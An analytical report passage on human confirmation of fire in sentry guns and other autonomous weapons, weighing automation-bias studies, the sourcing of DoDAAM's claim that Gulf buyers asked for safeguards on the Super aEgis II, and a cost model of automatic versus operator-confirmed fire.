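This was a memory test under uncertainty, and the volunteers were not soldiers. They could not look at the symbol again, whereas a turret operator can keep watching the person and zoom in. Those who kept their answer had also been more confident in it beforehand, at about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 among those who changed it. The result therefore applies best to an operator who sees only a warm shape at 1.5 km, and much less to one who can clearly see that the target is a deer.

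Soldiers did better in a task where they could see the answer for themselves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people of similar age from an earlier nine-country survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, while the survey group did so in 9.0%.

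Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). That is sensible if the testing was real, but it means that exaggerated sales claims could make operators less careful.

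Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting the algorithm's correct advice in about 45% of trials. A sentry gun operator who did the same could ignore a real attacker or shoot someone the software had correctly classed as harmless. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft.

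Trained gun crews may be less prone to automation bias than novices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four of those tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the others used paid online volunteers with little reason to try hard. An experiment in medicine is an exception. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

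The order of events may explain part of the difference. Kahn's cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the radiologists could see the suggestion as they read the images. A turret operator is in much the same position as the radiologists, because the alert is the reason for looking. The order of a list can also steer an expert's attention. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches, and examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

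Long shifts and false alarms also cause problems. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty military personnel who searched sonar images for threats during more than 24 hours awake. Software highlighted possible targets, with some false alarms and misses. The participants' accuracy held up, but they became worse at judging when they were right and trusted the software less. They worked without the software only while they were fresh, so the study did not measure how much it helped once they were tired. A tired gun operator who is just as accurate but less aware of their own mistakes may not know when to ask for a second opinion. Smith and colleagues also review earlier evidence that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore alerts, which is a serious risk where animals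 cause most alerts.

Having a second person confirm a target helps only if that person judges it independently. Samsung's SGR-A1 reportedly needed an operator and a commander for each gun, but a commander who hears "the system has an intruder" before looking may just agree. Advice from a person can be as persuasive as advice from a machine. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot adviser or a human one, then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After hearing advice, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answer.

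Better software will not necessarily make the operator's check more effective. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people reviewed pairs of different faces that commercial programs had wrongly matched. They caught some of the errors, but fewer when the programs were on stricter settings. A strict program rejects the obvious mismatches, so the mistakes that reach a person are the ones people also find hard to spot. Similarly, a turret that learned to ignore deer would send its operator fewer false alarms, but a larger share of them would be hard cases, such as a farmer with a spade.

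These results give only a rough idea of how much protection confirmation offers. If a turret classed ten animals as people in one night, it could fire at all ten in automatic mode. An operator who accepted errors at the cadets' rate would approve about one of those shots, and one who accepted them at the inexperienced radiologists' rate would approve about eight. For animals at close range, the true figure is probably about one or lower, because a person with a zoom camera can easily recognize a deer. Confirmation does much less to prevent the shooting of a harmless person, since the operator may have exactly the same information as the software and reach the same result.

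Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. A sentry gun's console could show the unlabeled image and have the operator record what they see before it displays the software's classification. This might take ten seconds, which an operator usually has when the target is a person crossing open ground.

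## The Gulf buyers and their reported request for safeguards

A gun that fires by itself will sometimes target the wrong person, and DoDAAM's customers reportedly worried about this. In the usual account, the company built a fully automatic turret, buyers in the Gulf asked for safeguards, and DoDAAM added human confirmation. The account of the request relies on what one engineer at the company told one journalist in 2015. There is reasonable evidence that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bought guns from DoDAAM, and weaker evidence that Qatar did.

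### Sales to the Emirates and Qatar

The earliest report of an export is from December 2010, when New Atlas wrote that DoDAAM had been "exporting units as far afield as the United Arab Emirates", without specifying the model. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the Super aEgis II was completed in 2010, so if this was the exported model, DoDAAM would have had to finish, sell and ship it within about a year. That is possible, especially if an early customer helped pay for development. But the exported guns could also have been older aEgis models, since DoDAAM was already in export talks with Middle Eastern countries in about 2007.

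Boulanin and Verbruggen write that DoDAAM "reportedly" exported turrets to air bases and other sites in Qatar and the UAE. A map in their SIPRI survey places both countries among those that "allegedly use" sentry guns without making them. Their source for the exports is *Killer robots: the soldiers that never sleep*, a July 2015 BBC article by Simon Parkin. Other summaries of the article place some of the turrets in Abu Dhabi.

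StrategyPage wrote in 2020 that "several Persian Gulf nations" used the turret to protect military facilities. "Several" usually means more than two, but StrategyPage did not name them, so this is poor evidence of a third buyer.

The UAE is the better-supported customer because two journalists named it five years apart. Both probably got the information from DoDAAM, one of them at a trade fair where the company was showing its product. A small firm might exaggerate its sales there, but inventing a government customer would be risky because that government could easily deny it. The sale therefore probably happened, though the 2010 report does not prove that it involved this turret.

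### Thirty turrets and a $40 million price

The sales figures also come from the BBC article, as partly copied by an anonymous blog in everthing24's *killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016). DoDAAM claimed to have sold more than 30 turrets since the launch, each as part of an integrated defence system that cost more than $40 million. The company had 150 employees at the time, most of them engineers.

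The price is for a whole security system, which probably included several turrets. If each of the thirty turrets had come with its own system, sales would have totaled at least $1.2 billion over five years, or about $1.6 million a year per employee. A firm of that size would be very unlikely to earn so much unless it passed most of the money on to subcontractors. With six turrets in each system, DoDAAM would have sold five systems for about $200 million, or roughly $270,000 a year per employee, which is much more plausible. Grouping the turrets this way also fits StrategyPage's description of the turret as one part of a larger security system that gives operators maps and video.

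Thirty turrets would not guard many places. A machine gun with an effective range of 1.8 km can cover at most 3.6 km of straight fence, so an air base with a 15 km perimeter would need about five turrets, and 30 could guard six such bases. If the buyer also wanted operators to recognize people at night anywhere along the fence, each turret could cover only about 1.1 km, so each base would need 14 and 30 would be enough for two bases.

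The number exported could be much smaller than 30, because DoDAAM's total may include sales within South Korea. StrategyPage reports that the South Korean army bought most of the turrets, which would leave fewer than 15 of the first 30 for foreign customers. The BBC article describes the turret as in active use at "numerous locations in the Middle East". Both statements could be true if many sites had only one or two turrets each, but StrategyPage gives no source for its claim about the army. Even 30 exports would be very few compared with the more than 20,000 ordinary remote weapon stations that, according to StrategyPage, the Norwegian company Kongsberg had delivered by 2020.

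None of these accounts gives a contract date, the number of turrets each country bought or the name of an air base. They also don't specify whether the buyer was an air force, a ministry, a palace guard or a power station operator. A sale might not appear in the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms even if it took place, because the register's main categories include only artillery of 75 mm calibre or more, and governments choose whether to report smaller weapons such as heavy machine guns.

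There is also very little information about how the exported turrets have performed. StrategyPage mentions "a few incidents" in which people entered a prohibited zone that one of the turrets was guarding. It gives no place, date or outcome, so readers cannot tell whether the people were attackers or maintenance workers who had lost their way, or whether the turret's operator warned them.

### The account of the request

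In the fullest account, Boulanin and Verbruggen report that DoDAAM designed the turret to do everything by itself, then added the three firing modes because prospective users feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to the company, all users at the time had chosen human confirmation.

The repost contains the remarks that seem to be the source of this account. A DoDAAM engineer named Park told the BBC that the original version "had an auto-firing system", "but all of our customers asked for safeguards to be implemented." He said they were concerned that "the gun might make a mistake", and that making the change "wasn't a problem for us" technologically. This part of the copy is probably accurate, because the quotation closely matches SIPRI's paraphrase, including the fear of a mistake and the word "safeguards". However, everthing24 is an anonymous blog, and the text could have been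 altered by careless copying.

The two versions differ in who made the request. Park spoke of "all of our customers", while SIPRI refers to "prospective users", who may never have bought anything. On Park's account, DoDAAM changed a product it had already sold or was about to deliver, whereas SIPRI's wording suggests it may have made the change to win orders. The BBC article may contain another passage that explains SIPRI's choice of words. If not, SIPRI seems to have inferred that people asking for a design change had probably not yet bought the turret.

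SIPRI's description of the original design also goes further than Park's remark. In the part that the blog copied, Park did not say that the first version could fire only by itself, and a turret with an auto-firing system can also have a manual mode. Someone who reads only the SIPRI survey could easily think that the early Super aEgis II gave its operator no say in the shooting, but the evidence for that is weak.

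SIPRI's November 2017 survey says that all "current users" chose human confirmation, but its footnote for the claim cites only a BBC article from July 2015. The claim therefore would not cover a customer who bought a turret or changed the setting in 2016.

DoDAAM may also have been unable to check the claim. The company would know which setting it had installed at delivery, and its engineers might see the setting again when they serviced a turret, but it would not necessarily know what a base commander had selected later. If customers could switch modes themselves, DoDAAM's statement would mainly be evidence of what they had ordered. It would be much stronger evidence of how they used the gun if only DoDAAM could unlock automatic fire.

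### Several accounts from one interview

In the SIPRI survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen cite only Parkin's article for the request, the revised modes and the customers' choice, so the survey does not independently confirm the story. They interviewed experts for other parts of their research and took the turret's technical figures from DoDAAM's website, but they cite neither for this passage. They also qualify the request with "reportedly" and the customers' choice with "according to DODAAM". Later writers who omit those words present a company's statement as a research finding.

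StrategyPage's 2020 article is not a clear second source either. It wrongly dates the turret's launch to 2015, the year the BBC article appeared, so its writer most likely relied on that article or on something derived from it. The only customer requests it mentions are for automatic fire, the opposite of a safeguard. DoDAAM may have offered automatic fire separately, or the writer may have misremembered a story about customers who asked for more safety.

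Only a source other than the seller could confirm that the Gulf buyers asked for safeguards. A Gulf air force tender requiring a password would be strong evidence, as would a contract listing the firing modes, especially if it was dated. A Korean official who handled the export or an officer who operated the turret could also confirm the request. None of the published accounts described here quotes such a person or document.

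The request is still plausible, because other armed forces have had similar worries. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that military personnel often do not trust autonomous systems to be safe and reliable. They also describe American, British and German projects to build loitering weapons with a fully autonomous mode. Loitering weapons circle over an area until they find something to attack. All of these projects ended before the weapons entered service, partly because letting machines choose targets was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times.

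Israel's Harpy family offers a precedent for adding human confirmation to an existing weapon. The original Harpy, a loitering weapon that attacks radar stations, works entirely by itself after launch. Its successors, the Harop and the Harpy NG, can do the same but also have a mode that keeps a person in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say whether customers asked for that mode, so the comparison shows only that a manufacturer might make such a change.

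A buyer didn't need special knowledge to see the danger. A reader who commented on New Atlas's article objected that nobody would want a deer grazing in front of the gun to trigger a battle. An officer responsible for an air base, with fuel trucks, cleaners and his own patrols moving around it, had stronger reasons to worry. At least one customer very likely raised the subject. But because the danger was so obvious, an engineer could easily have combined many ordinary conversations about safety into one story.

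### The manual mode of 2010

The story is hard to reconcile with the earliest descriptions of the turret. New Atlas's report from the 2010 show and the catalogue entry both list manual and automatic fire, so an operator could apparently control the firing when the turret was first shown, five years before Park said safeguards had been added.

| Source | Date | How the turret fires | Request for safeguards |
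|---|---|---|---|
| New Atlas | 2010 | Autonomously or manually | Not mentioned |
| Army Guide | Undated | Manually or autonomously, "with Safety" | Not mentioned |
| BBC, in everthing24's repost | 2015 | Original version had "auto-firing" | From all customers |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen | 2017 | By itself in the original design, then in three modes | From prospective users |
| StrategyPage | 2020 | Usually by remote control, but can be automatic | Not mentioned |

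The catalogue is undated, which weakens it as evidence. Its entry for the Super aEgis II cites old versions of two American military standards. The US Department of Defense replaced the cited version of the durability standard in 2008 and that of the electromagnetic interference standard in 2007. DoDAAM may therefore have written the text before the 2010 show or copied it from an older gun's brochure. But manufacturers often keep citing old versions of standards, so this is weak evidence of when the text was written.

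Copying is likely, because Army Guide uses the same words about manual and autonomous firing "with Safety" for the original aEgis and the Super aEgis I. The Super aEgis I entry adds that the robot "remotely fires on demand", which suggests that it fires only when an operator commands it. The catalogue is also carelessly compiled. Its aEgis II entry includes a description of a cockpit trainer for the F-4 fighter, apparently left over from one of DoDAAM's simulator brochures. "With Safety" may therefore have been a stock phrase that DoDAAM used for every gun, and it could refer to anything from a password to an ordinary safety catch.

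"Fully autonomous" is also a loose term. The defence publisher Janes describes another maker's weapon station as "fully autonomous" but adds that a human "remains on the loop". The autonomous mode that DoDAAM advertised in 2010 could likewise have included an operator who watched the screen and could stop the gun. New Atlas described a turret "firing first and asking questions later", which suggests otherwise, but this was probably a joke.

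The accounts could be reconciled if customers made their request before the 2010 show. The smaller aEgis had nearly the same safeguard, its control-room setting, by about 2007. Customers for the older guns could have asked for it, and DoDAAM could have carried it over to the Super aEgis II. Park's "original version" would then be a prototype or an early aEgis. However, this does not fit SIPRI's account well, because Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a revision of the Super aEgis II itself.

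Alternatively, the 2010 turret may have let operators switch freely between manual and automatic modes, with DoDAAM adding a stronger lock later. A buyer could reasonably want more than a manual mode if an operator could put the gun in automatic by carelessly flicking a switch. Neither New Atlas nor the catalogue mentions a password, but SIPRI describes one as part of the revised design. This explanation also fits Park's remark that the change was technically easy, since a password is much simpler to add than a new way of recognizing targets.

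The safeguards may also have resulted from several requests and revisions rather than one of each. Buyers of expensive weapons usually negotiate over details, and safety locks are an obvious subject. Park, speaking to a journalist five years after the launch, may have summarized several negotiations in a few sentences. His account could then be broadly true but misleading about the order of events.

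The documents fit best with DoDAAM adding the password lock after the 2010 show, though none of them confirms that timing. The company had promoted firing under human direction for years before the Super aEgis II appeared, so the least likely version is that it offered a gun with no manual control until alarmed customers made it add some, which is what people most often take from the SIPRI survey.

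### Who asked, and what DoDAAM gained

The idea that Gulf buyers asked for the safeguards is an inference from the two known foreign customers, the UAE and Qatar. Neither SIPRI nor Park, in the part of the interview that the blog copied, says so. The inference is reasonable, because if "all of our customers" asked, the UAE must have been among them, and so must Qatar if it had bought the turret by then. But the South Korean army was the most obvious prospective user of a gun designed for the Korean border, and if it bought most of the turrets, as StrategyPage reports, it was also DoDAAM's most important customer. The safeguards could then have begun as a Korean requirement that the company later offered to everyone.

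The "customer" may also have been a middleman. DoDAAM sold the turrets as parts of larger security systems, and a construction or electronics company could have bought them for an air base. Such a company might have asked for a lock because it could be held responsible for an accident during installation or training. In that case, the request would be weak evidence of how a Gulf government wanted to use the gun.

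Park's statement that "all" customers asked for safeguards means less if there were few customers. Thirty turrets in five or six security systems could have gone to only two or three governments. If two of them bought from the same brochure and received the same standard settings, their agreement would not be strong evidence that each had separately weighed the dangers of automatic fire. A customer's decision to reject automatic fire after testing it would be more informative, but Park's quoted remarks do not describe such a test.

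DoDAAM had good reasons to tell the story. Governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2013, and campaigners wanted a ban. A company with an automatic gun to sell could reassure critics by saying that every customer kept a person in charge. The story also made the limit on the gun look like the customers' choice rather than a technical weakness. Park's remark that the change had been no technical problem could assure cautious buyers that DoDAAM would fit a lock, while suggesting to those who wanted automatic fire that the gun was capable of it.

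But the story was also awkward for the company, because Park was telling an international audience that every customer had worried about his gun making a mistake. If he had wanted only to reassure people, he could have said that DoDAAM designed the safeguards on its own initiative. Because he credited the customers instead, it is more likely that at least some of them did ask for safeguards.

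## Do export markets decide how much autonomy vendors offer?

If DoDAAM's customers did ask for safeguards, they restrained a gun that its maker was ready to sell without them. Other buyers might do the same, and then armies' self-interest would limit automatic fire even without a treaty. The argument has four steps:

1. A vendor can change a gun's firing mode cheaply.
2. The buyer bears most of the cost when the gun shoots the wrong person.
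3. Buyers therefore prefer human confirmation to automatic fire.
4. Vendors supply what buyers prefer, so foreign customers decide how much autonomy an exported gun has.

The argument is strongest for a gun that guards a busy air base against people on foot. It is weaker for a gun that guards a border, and weaker still for one that shoots at drones or missiles.

### Where the argument can fail

Changing the mode is cheap for a gun like the Super aEgis II, which already has cameras, a data link and a console. Adding a password takes some software and perhaps a lock. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the US Army's acquisitions chief, Bruce Jette, said in 2019 that developers could first build a system that selects targets and fires without people, then add an interface for any "safety concerns". DoDAAM reportedly worked in the same order.

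For some other weapons, a lock is not enough to put an operator in control. Israel's original Harpy loitering weapon finds radar stations by the signals they emit, so an operator would have no picture to judge. Its successor, the Harop, has a human-guided mode that relies on optical and infrared sensors, according to SIPRI. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), offered customers the choice of human guidance by developing a new weapon, which costs far more than changing a setting.

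A sentry gun avoids this expense because a lock can be added cheaply, but such a lock can usually be removed cheaply too. Buyers may therefore decide how a gun is set when it arrives without limiting what it can do later.

When a gun wrongly shoots someone, that person suffers most, and the buyer may suffer very little. A government whose gun kills a smuggler or a foreign shepherd at a remote fence might face no lawsuit and hardly any publicity. The buyer has more to lose at an air base, such as those in the Gulf where DoDAAM's turrets are reportedly installed. The people nearest to the gun there are the buyer's own airmen and contractors, and a stray burst could hit a parked aircraft.

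Buyers have also accepted weapons that attack without anyone's approval. *Slippery Slope*, Slijper's 2019 report for the Dutch peace organization PAX, lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey as foreign customers for the Harpy, which attacks radars. These sales show that buyers don't reject automatic weapons in general. They may still want a person to confirm human targets, because harmless people are far more common near most guns than harmless radars are near a battlefield.

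A buyer might also want confirmation for everyday use but automatic fire in a war. The Super aEgis II would suit such a buyer, since DoDAAM reportedly added confirmation and kept both automatic modes. If so, customers' caution affected how the gun was set, but DoDAAM still offered full autonomy.

Finally, vendors often design for their own government first. The Australian company DefendTex makes the Drone 40, a small armed drone that a soldier can fire from a grenade launcher. Slijper quotes its chief executive, Travis Reddy, as saying that Australia's defence ministry has "very strict rules" on autonomy, so a person must always be in or on the loop. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser 2021), a study of ten weapons for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports that the Australian government largely funded the drone and that British forces also bought it. Australian rules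 therefore already required human control of the drone the British bought. A vendor with few sales at home has to pay more attention to foreign buyers, and DoDAAM may have been one.

### When automatic fire pays

A buyer can compare the two settings by what each would cost in a year. Automatic fire is worth having only if

*a* · *q* · *V* > *b* · *e* · *L*

The left side is the damage that automatic fire prevents, where *a* is the number of hostile intrusions a year, *q* is the chance that waiting for a person lets an intrusion succeed, and *V* is the loss if it does. The right side is the damage that automatic fire causes, where *b* is the number of harmless people the gun detects in a year, *e* is the share it fires on, and *L* is the buyer's loss from each shooting.

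The terms *q* and *e* are easy to overestimate, because *q* excludes attacks that would have succeeded anyway and *e* excludes mistakes that the operator would have approved. *q* is usually small against people crossing open ground on foot, because an operator has minutes to decide.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| | Air base full of staff | Empty border strip |
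|---|---|---|
| Hostile intrusions a year (*a*) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance that waiting lets one succeed (*q*) | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if it succeeds (*V*) | $100 million | $20 million |
| **Damage prevented a year** | **$2.5 million** | **$2 million** |
| Harmless people detected a year (*b*) | 20,000 | 1 |
| Share wrongly fired on (*e*) | 0.1% | 20% |
| Buyer's loss from each (*L*) | $5 million | $5 million |
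| **Damage caused a year** | **$100 million** | **$1 million** |

The gun wrongly fires on a much larger share of people at the border because it treats almost anyone there as an intruder, while its users at the base can exclude roads and working areas.

At the air base, automatic fire would do far more harm than good. The gun would shoot 20 harmless people a year and prevent one successful attack every 40 years. The benefit would equal the harm only if the gun fired on just one in 40,000 harmless people, or if the base faced 20 intrusions a year.

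Automatic fire benefits the buyer at the border only while the strip stays empty. The advantage would disappear if two harmless people entered the strip each year, and StrategyPage reports that most of the people South Korea detects crossing the DMZ are trying to escape from the North. A dead deer costs the buyer almost nothing, but soldiers on the other side may hear the shots and fire back. If each mistaken burst had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a clash that cost $1 billion, its expected cost would be $1 million, and shooting at three deer a year would make automatic fire a bad choice.

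The result also depends heavily on whose losses count. If the government at the border expected to lose only $100,000 for each stranger its gun killed, automatic fire would be worthwhile for it until the gun was detecting 100 harmless people a year and shooting 20 of them. The deaths barely affect the calculation because *L* measures only the buyer's loss, not the victims'. A buyer's self-interest therefore protects people it would be held accountable for harming, but may not protect others.

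Automatic fire saves on staff only if it is unsupervised, since supervised fire still needs someone to watch. Keeping one operator at a screen around the clock takes about five people, who might cost $300,000 a year in total. At the base, that saving is small compared with the $100 million cost of mistaken shootings, but at the border it would raise the benefit of automatic fire from $2 million to $2.3 million.

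A war could reverse the result at the same air base. If intrusions rose to 20 a year and harmless detections fell to 2,000 because most staff stayed under cover, automatic fire would prevent $100 million of damage and cause $10 million. A buyer who expected this might choose human confirmation in peacetime and still pay for a gun that could be switched to automatic fire.

Buyers consider more than expected losses. An officer whose gun killed a colleague could lose his career, but he might escape blame for an intrusion that a faster gun could have stopped. He would choose human confirmation even where the formula slightly favoured automatic fire. A government that feared a surprise attack more than an accident would tend to prefer automatic fire.

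### What other vendors advertised and delivered

If foreign buyers generally push vendors towards confirmation, other weapons should show signs of it. SIPRI, Slijper and Kayser describe six useful comparisons: two sentry guns and four flying weapons.

| Weapon | What the maker or reports described | What buyers received | Buyer's request documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1, South Korea | Alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire | South Korean army tried it abroad; later retired | No |
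| Sentry Tech, Israel | Alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire | Israeli forces used it at the Gaza border | No |
| Harpy, Israel | Finds and attacks radars by itself | Four foreign armed forces bought it | No |
| Harop, Israel | Operator can guide it and stop an attack; also has an automatic mode | Azerbaijan reportedly used the operator's mode | No |
| Kargu and Kargu-2, Turkey | "Fire-and-forget" attack on coordinates | Turkish forces received about 150 by 2019; settings unclear | No |
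| Blowfish, China | Attacks by itself after an operator approves | Chinese military reportedly ordered it; settings unclear | No |

The two sentry guns are the closest comparison with the Super aEgis II, and they fit the market argument poorly. South Korea and Israel each developed one for its own borders and put an operator in charge of firing, without a foreign customer having to ask for it. The South Korean army tried the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it was operating its own weapon there, so the trials are not evidence about export demand.

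The Harpy shows that automatic weapons can attract foreign buyers and imitators. China bought it in the 1990s, which angered the United States, and the Chinese company AVIC later produced a close copy, the ASN-301. Taiwan's state arms developer also has a similar weapon but says the resemblance is a coincidence. AVIC first displayed the ASN-301 at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2017, two years after DoDAAM's engineer said that every customer had wanted safeguards. Slijper reports no Gulf purchase of the ASN-301, but AVIC evidently thought that buyers at the fair might want a weapon that finds its own targets.

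The Harop is better evidence for the market argument, because a foreign customer had both modes to choose from. Azerbaijan's forces used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 against six Armenian targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers. SIPRI reports that they apparently used the human-in-the-loop mode, in which the operator supervises the weapon and can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact. If the weapon attacks unless the operator intervenes, this mode is closer to supervised automatic fire than to human confirmation.

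Azerbaijan's choice may also have had little to do with caution about civilians, since a buyer can want a person in control to make a weapon more effective. SIPRI writes that users seem to reserve the automatic mode for radars and to prefer a human operator against valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. An operator can pick the most important vehicle and avoid wasting an expensive weapon on a decoy.

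The Turkish company STM advertised that its Kargu, a small exploding drone with four rotors, could "autonomously fire-and-forget" once someone entered the target's coordinates. In that use, a person chooses where the drone strikes and the drone completes the attack alone. STM was also adding facial recognition, which could let the drone choose among the people it finds. Flying to coordinates does not establish the claim, which Slijper repeats from *New Scientist*, that Turkey would be the first country to use drones that find, track and kill people without human intervention. A United Nations panel later described the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon in its account of fighting in Libya in 2020, but it did not show that one had attacked a person whom no operator had selected.

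The Blowfish is an unmanned helicopter about two metres long, which can carry machine guns, mortar shells or a grenade launcher. Its Chinese maker, Ziyan, says the helicopter's software recognizes people and vehicles. Kayser reports that a group of Blowfish, once ordered to attack, coordinates and engages the target by itself. A human approves the attack by giving the order, but that approval may cover more than the password and manual command on DoDAAM's turret. If an operator can approve an attack by ten helicopters with one order, there may be nobody checking what each of them shoots at.

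IAI says that an operator can stop an attack by the Mini Harpy, a newer weapon, at any stage, but it also lists "fully autonomous" operation as an option. Kayser observes that some firms use "autonomy" to make a product sound innovative, while others stress human decisions because they know the subject is controversial. Advertisements are therefore poor evidence of how a delivered weapon works, though they are better evidence of what a company expects to attract customers. IAI seems to expect that some customers want an operator involved and others do not.

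None of the accounts of these six weapons quotes a foreign customer who asked for more human control. Sales contracts are usually secret, so such requests could have been common. Almost all the direct evidence for the market argument is a story from the seller, DoDAAM.

### Guns that shoot at drones and missiles

Systems that fire automatically at missiles and aircraft already have a large market. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems in 2017, and far fewer that make them, so most owners must have bought theirs abroad. These systems can generally fire either after human confirmation or automatically under human supervision. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns, which shoot at missiles in the last moments before impact, normally use the supervised automatic mode.

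In the cost model, such a gun has a high *q*, because waiting for a person to decide would often let the missile hit. It can also have a low *b*. The American Phalanx gun engages only objects that are approaching, on course to hit what it protects, and flying within a set range of speeds. A person or a parked car cannot meet those conditions, but an aircraft sometimes can, so crews give the system the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft.

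Small drones are a harder case than missiles because they are much slower, can be mistaken for birds or friendly drones, and often fly low over people. The Bullfrog, a gun turret from Allen Control Systems in Texas, uses cameras and software to find a drone, follow it and aim a machine gun at it. It is a particularly useful test because its announced buyers include both South Korea and the UAE.

Allen Control Systems says publicly that a person fires its gun. *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* (Mathews, March 2025) describes an operator pressing a button to shoot. The company told Mathews that a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect it, because it automated only the aiming and humans kept full control.

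In November 2025, Allen Control Systems announced contracts to supply Bullfrogs to the armed forces of South Korea and the UAE, along with training and maintenance. The announcement calls the Bullfrogs "autonomous weapon systems" and does not mention who authorizes fire. Axios reported that the company would not disclose how many it was shipping or what the deals were worth.

Two defence publications then described the operator's role differently. According to Army Recognition's *U.S.'s Bullfrog Counter-UAS system wins South Korea-UAE orders* (2025), the version with an M240 machine gun keeps a human-in-the-loop command to fire. Sengupta wrote in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* that the system was fully autonomous with a human on the loop. If the terms are used strictly, the gun could fire without operator action only under the second description.

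The difference may come from loose wording, or the Bullfrog may have more than one mode. Army Recognition's description is more specific and matches what the company had told Mathews. But it covers only the M240 version, and Allen Control Systems did not say which version either country had ordered. Roaten reports in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* that the other three versions had not yet entered service in December 2025, so the M240 version is the most likely for early deliveries.

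In July 2026 the company announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen the Bullfrog for an air defence system carried on two light vehicles. TechSpot reported that the first prototype contract was worth $6.2 million and that the software presents targets to an operator, who must give the command to fire. The maker has therefore described the same arrangement before and after the Korean and Emirati orders, which gives no sign that those customers changed it.

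Cost is pushing armies towards guns like this. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) compares Iranian Shahed drones, which can cost about $35,000, with interceptor missiles that cost about $4 million. Allen Control Systems advertises a cost per kill "as low as $10". If a machine-gun cartridge costs about a dollar, $10 buys ten rounds, which the M240 version fires in less than a second. The figure leaves out the turret, the crew and every burst that misses, but even at a thousand times that figure, a kill would cost far less than the missile.

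Operator confirmation is practical against one drone but much less so against many. The M240 version has an effective range of about 800 m, which a drone flying at 40 m per second crosses in 20 seconds. If aiming, approval and firing took four seconds for each drone, one gun could engage five before the rest arrived. An operator facing ten would have to approve shots without properly checking each target, or let some drones through.

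Under the cost model, automatic fire could prevent much more damage than it causes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 drones a year attack an air base, that waiting for a person lets 30% of them succeed, and that each success costs $3 million. Automatic fire would prevent $45 million of damage a year. If it also fired at 100 birds and friendly drones a year, at an average cost of $20,000 each, those mistakes would cost $2 million.

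Crewed aircraft could change that result. If the base had 10,000 take-offs and landings a year and a mistaken burst would cost $100 million, automatic fire would cost more than it saved once the gun fired on more than about one flight in 23,000. Bullets that miss a drone also fall to the ground, possibly on the base. A buyer could reduce these risks by allowing automatic fire only in certain directions or while no aircraft were nearby.

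Allen Control Systems has also launched an optical system to reduce the risk to friendly drones. It lets them identify themselves to friendly forces without radio signals. If the system works, operators will have one less reason to check each target, and automatic fire will become more attractive.

So far, the Bullfrog's maker still seems to present human confirmation as part of the system, even though the targets are drones rather than people. It is unknown whether South Korea or the UAE wanted this. The company sells to the US armed forces and has told a journalist that human control keeps it out of a diplomatic dispute, so it has reasons to keep the confirmation button regardless of what its foreign customers want.

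A counter-drone gun can also be pointed at people. TechSpot describes company footage in which the Bullfrog switches from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and the company promises in its announcement accurate fire "at any target". Buyers who demand automatic fire against drone swarms may acquire guns that could also fire automatically at people. A maker could prevent that by limiting automatic fire to targets above the horizon, although drones sometimes fly lower than the gun.

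The same could happen to ordinary remote weapon stations. Barth (2026), in *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, reports that US Army engineers tested software in April 2026 that lets the army's standard station shoot down drones from a moving vehicle. The software improves the aim, and Barth does not say who authorizes the shot. The article also includes a photograph of a soldier using the same type of station to watch for people crossing the border in Texas in May. Software that an army buys to shoot down drones could therefore end up on a station used mostly to watch people.

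### Newer South Korean guns

The UAE is interested in a South Korean gun that would need automatic fire much more than DoDAAM's turret does. Bizhankook's *UAE Shows Unusual Interest in CIWS-II Currently Under Development by LIG Nex1* reports that South Korea's arms procurement agency has discussed the CIWS-II with the Emirates several times. LIG Nex1 is developing this close-in gun to protect ships from drones and missiles, including supersonic missiles. A land version could guard runways and command posts. South Korea plans to finish development in 2027 and deploy the gun by 2030.

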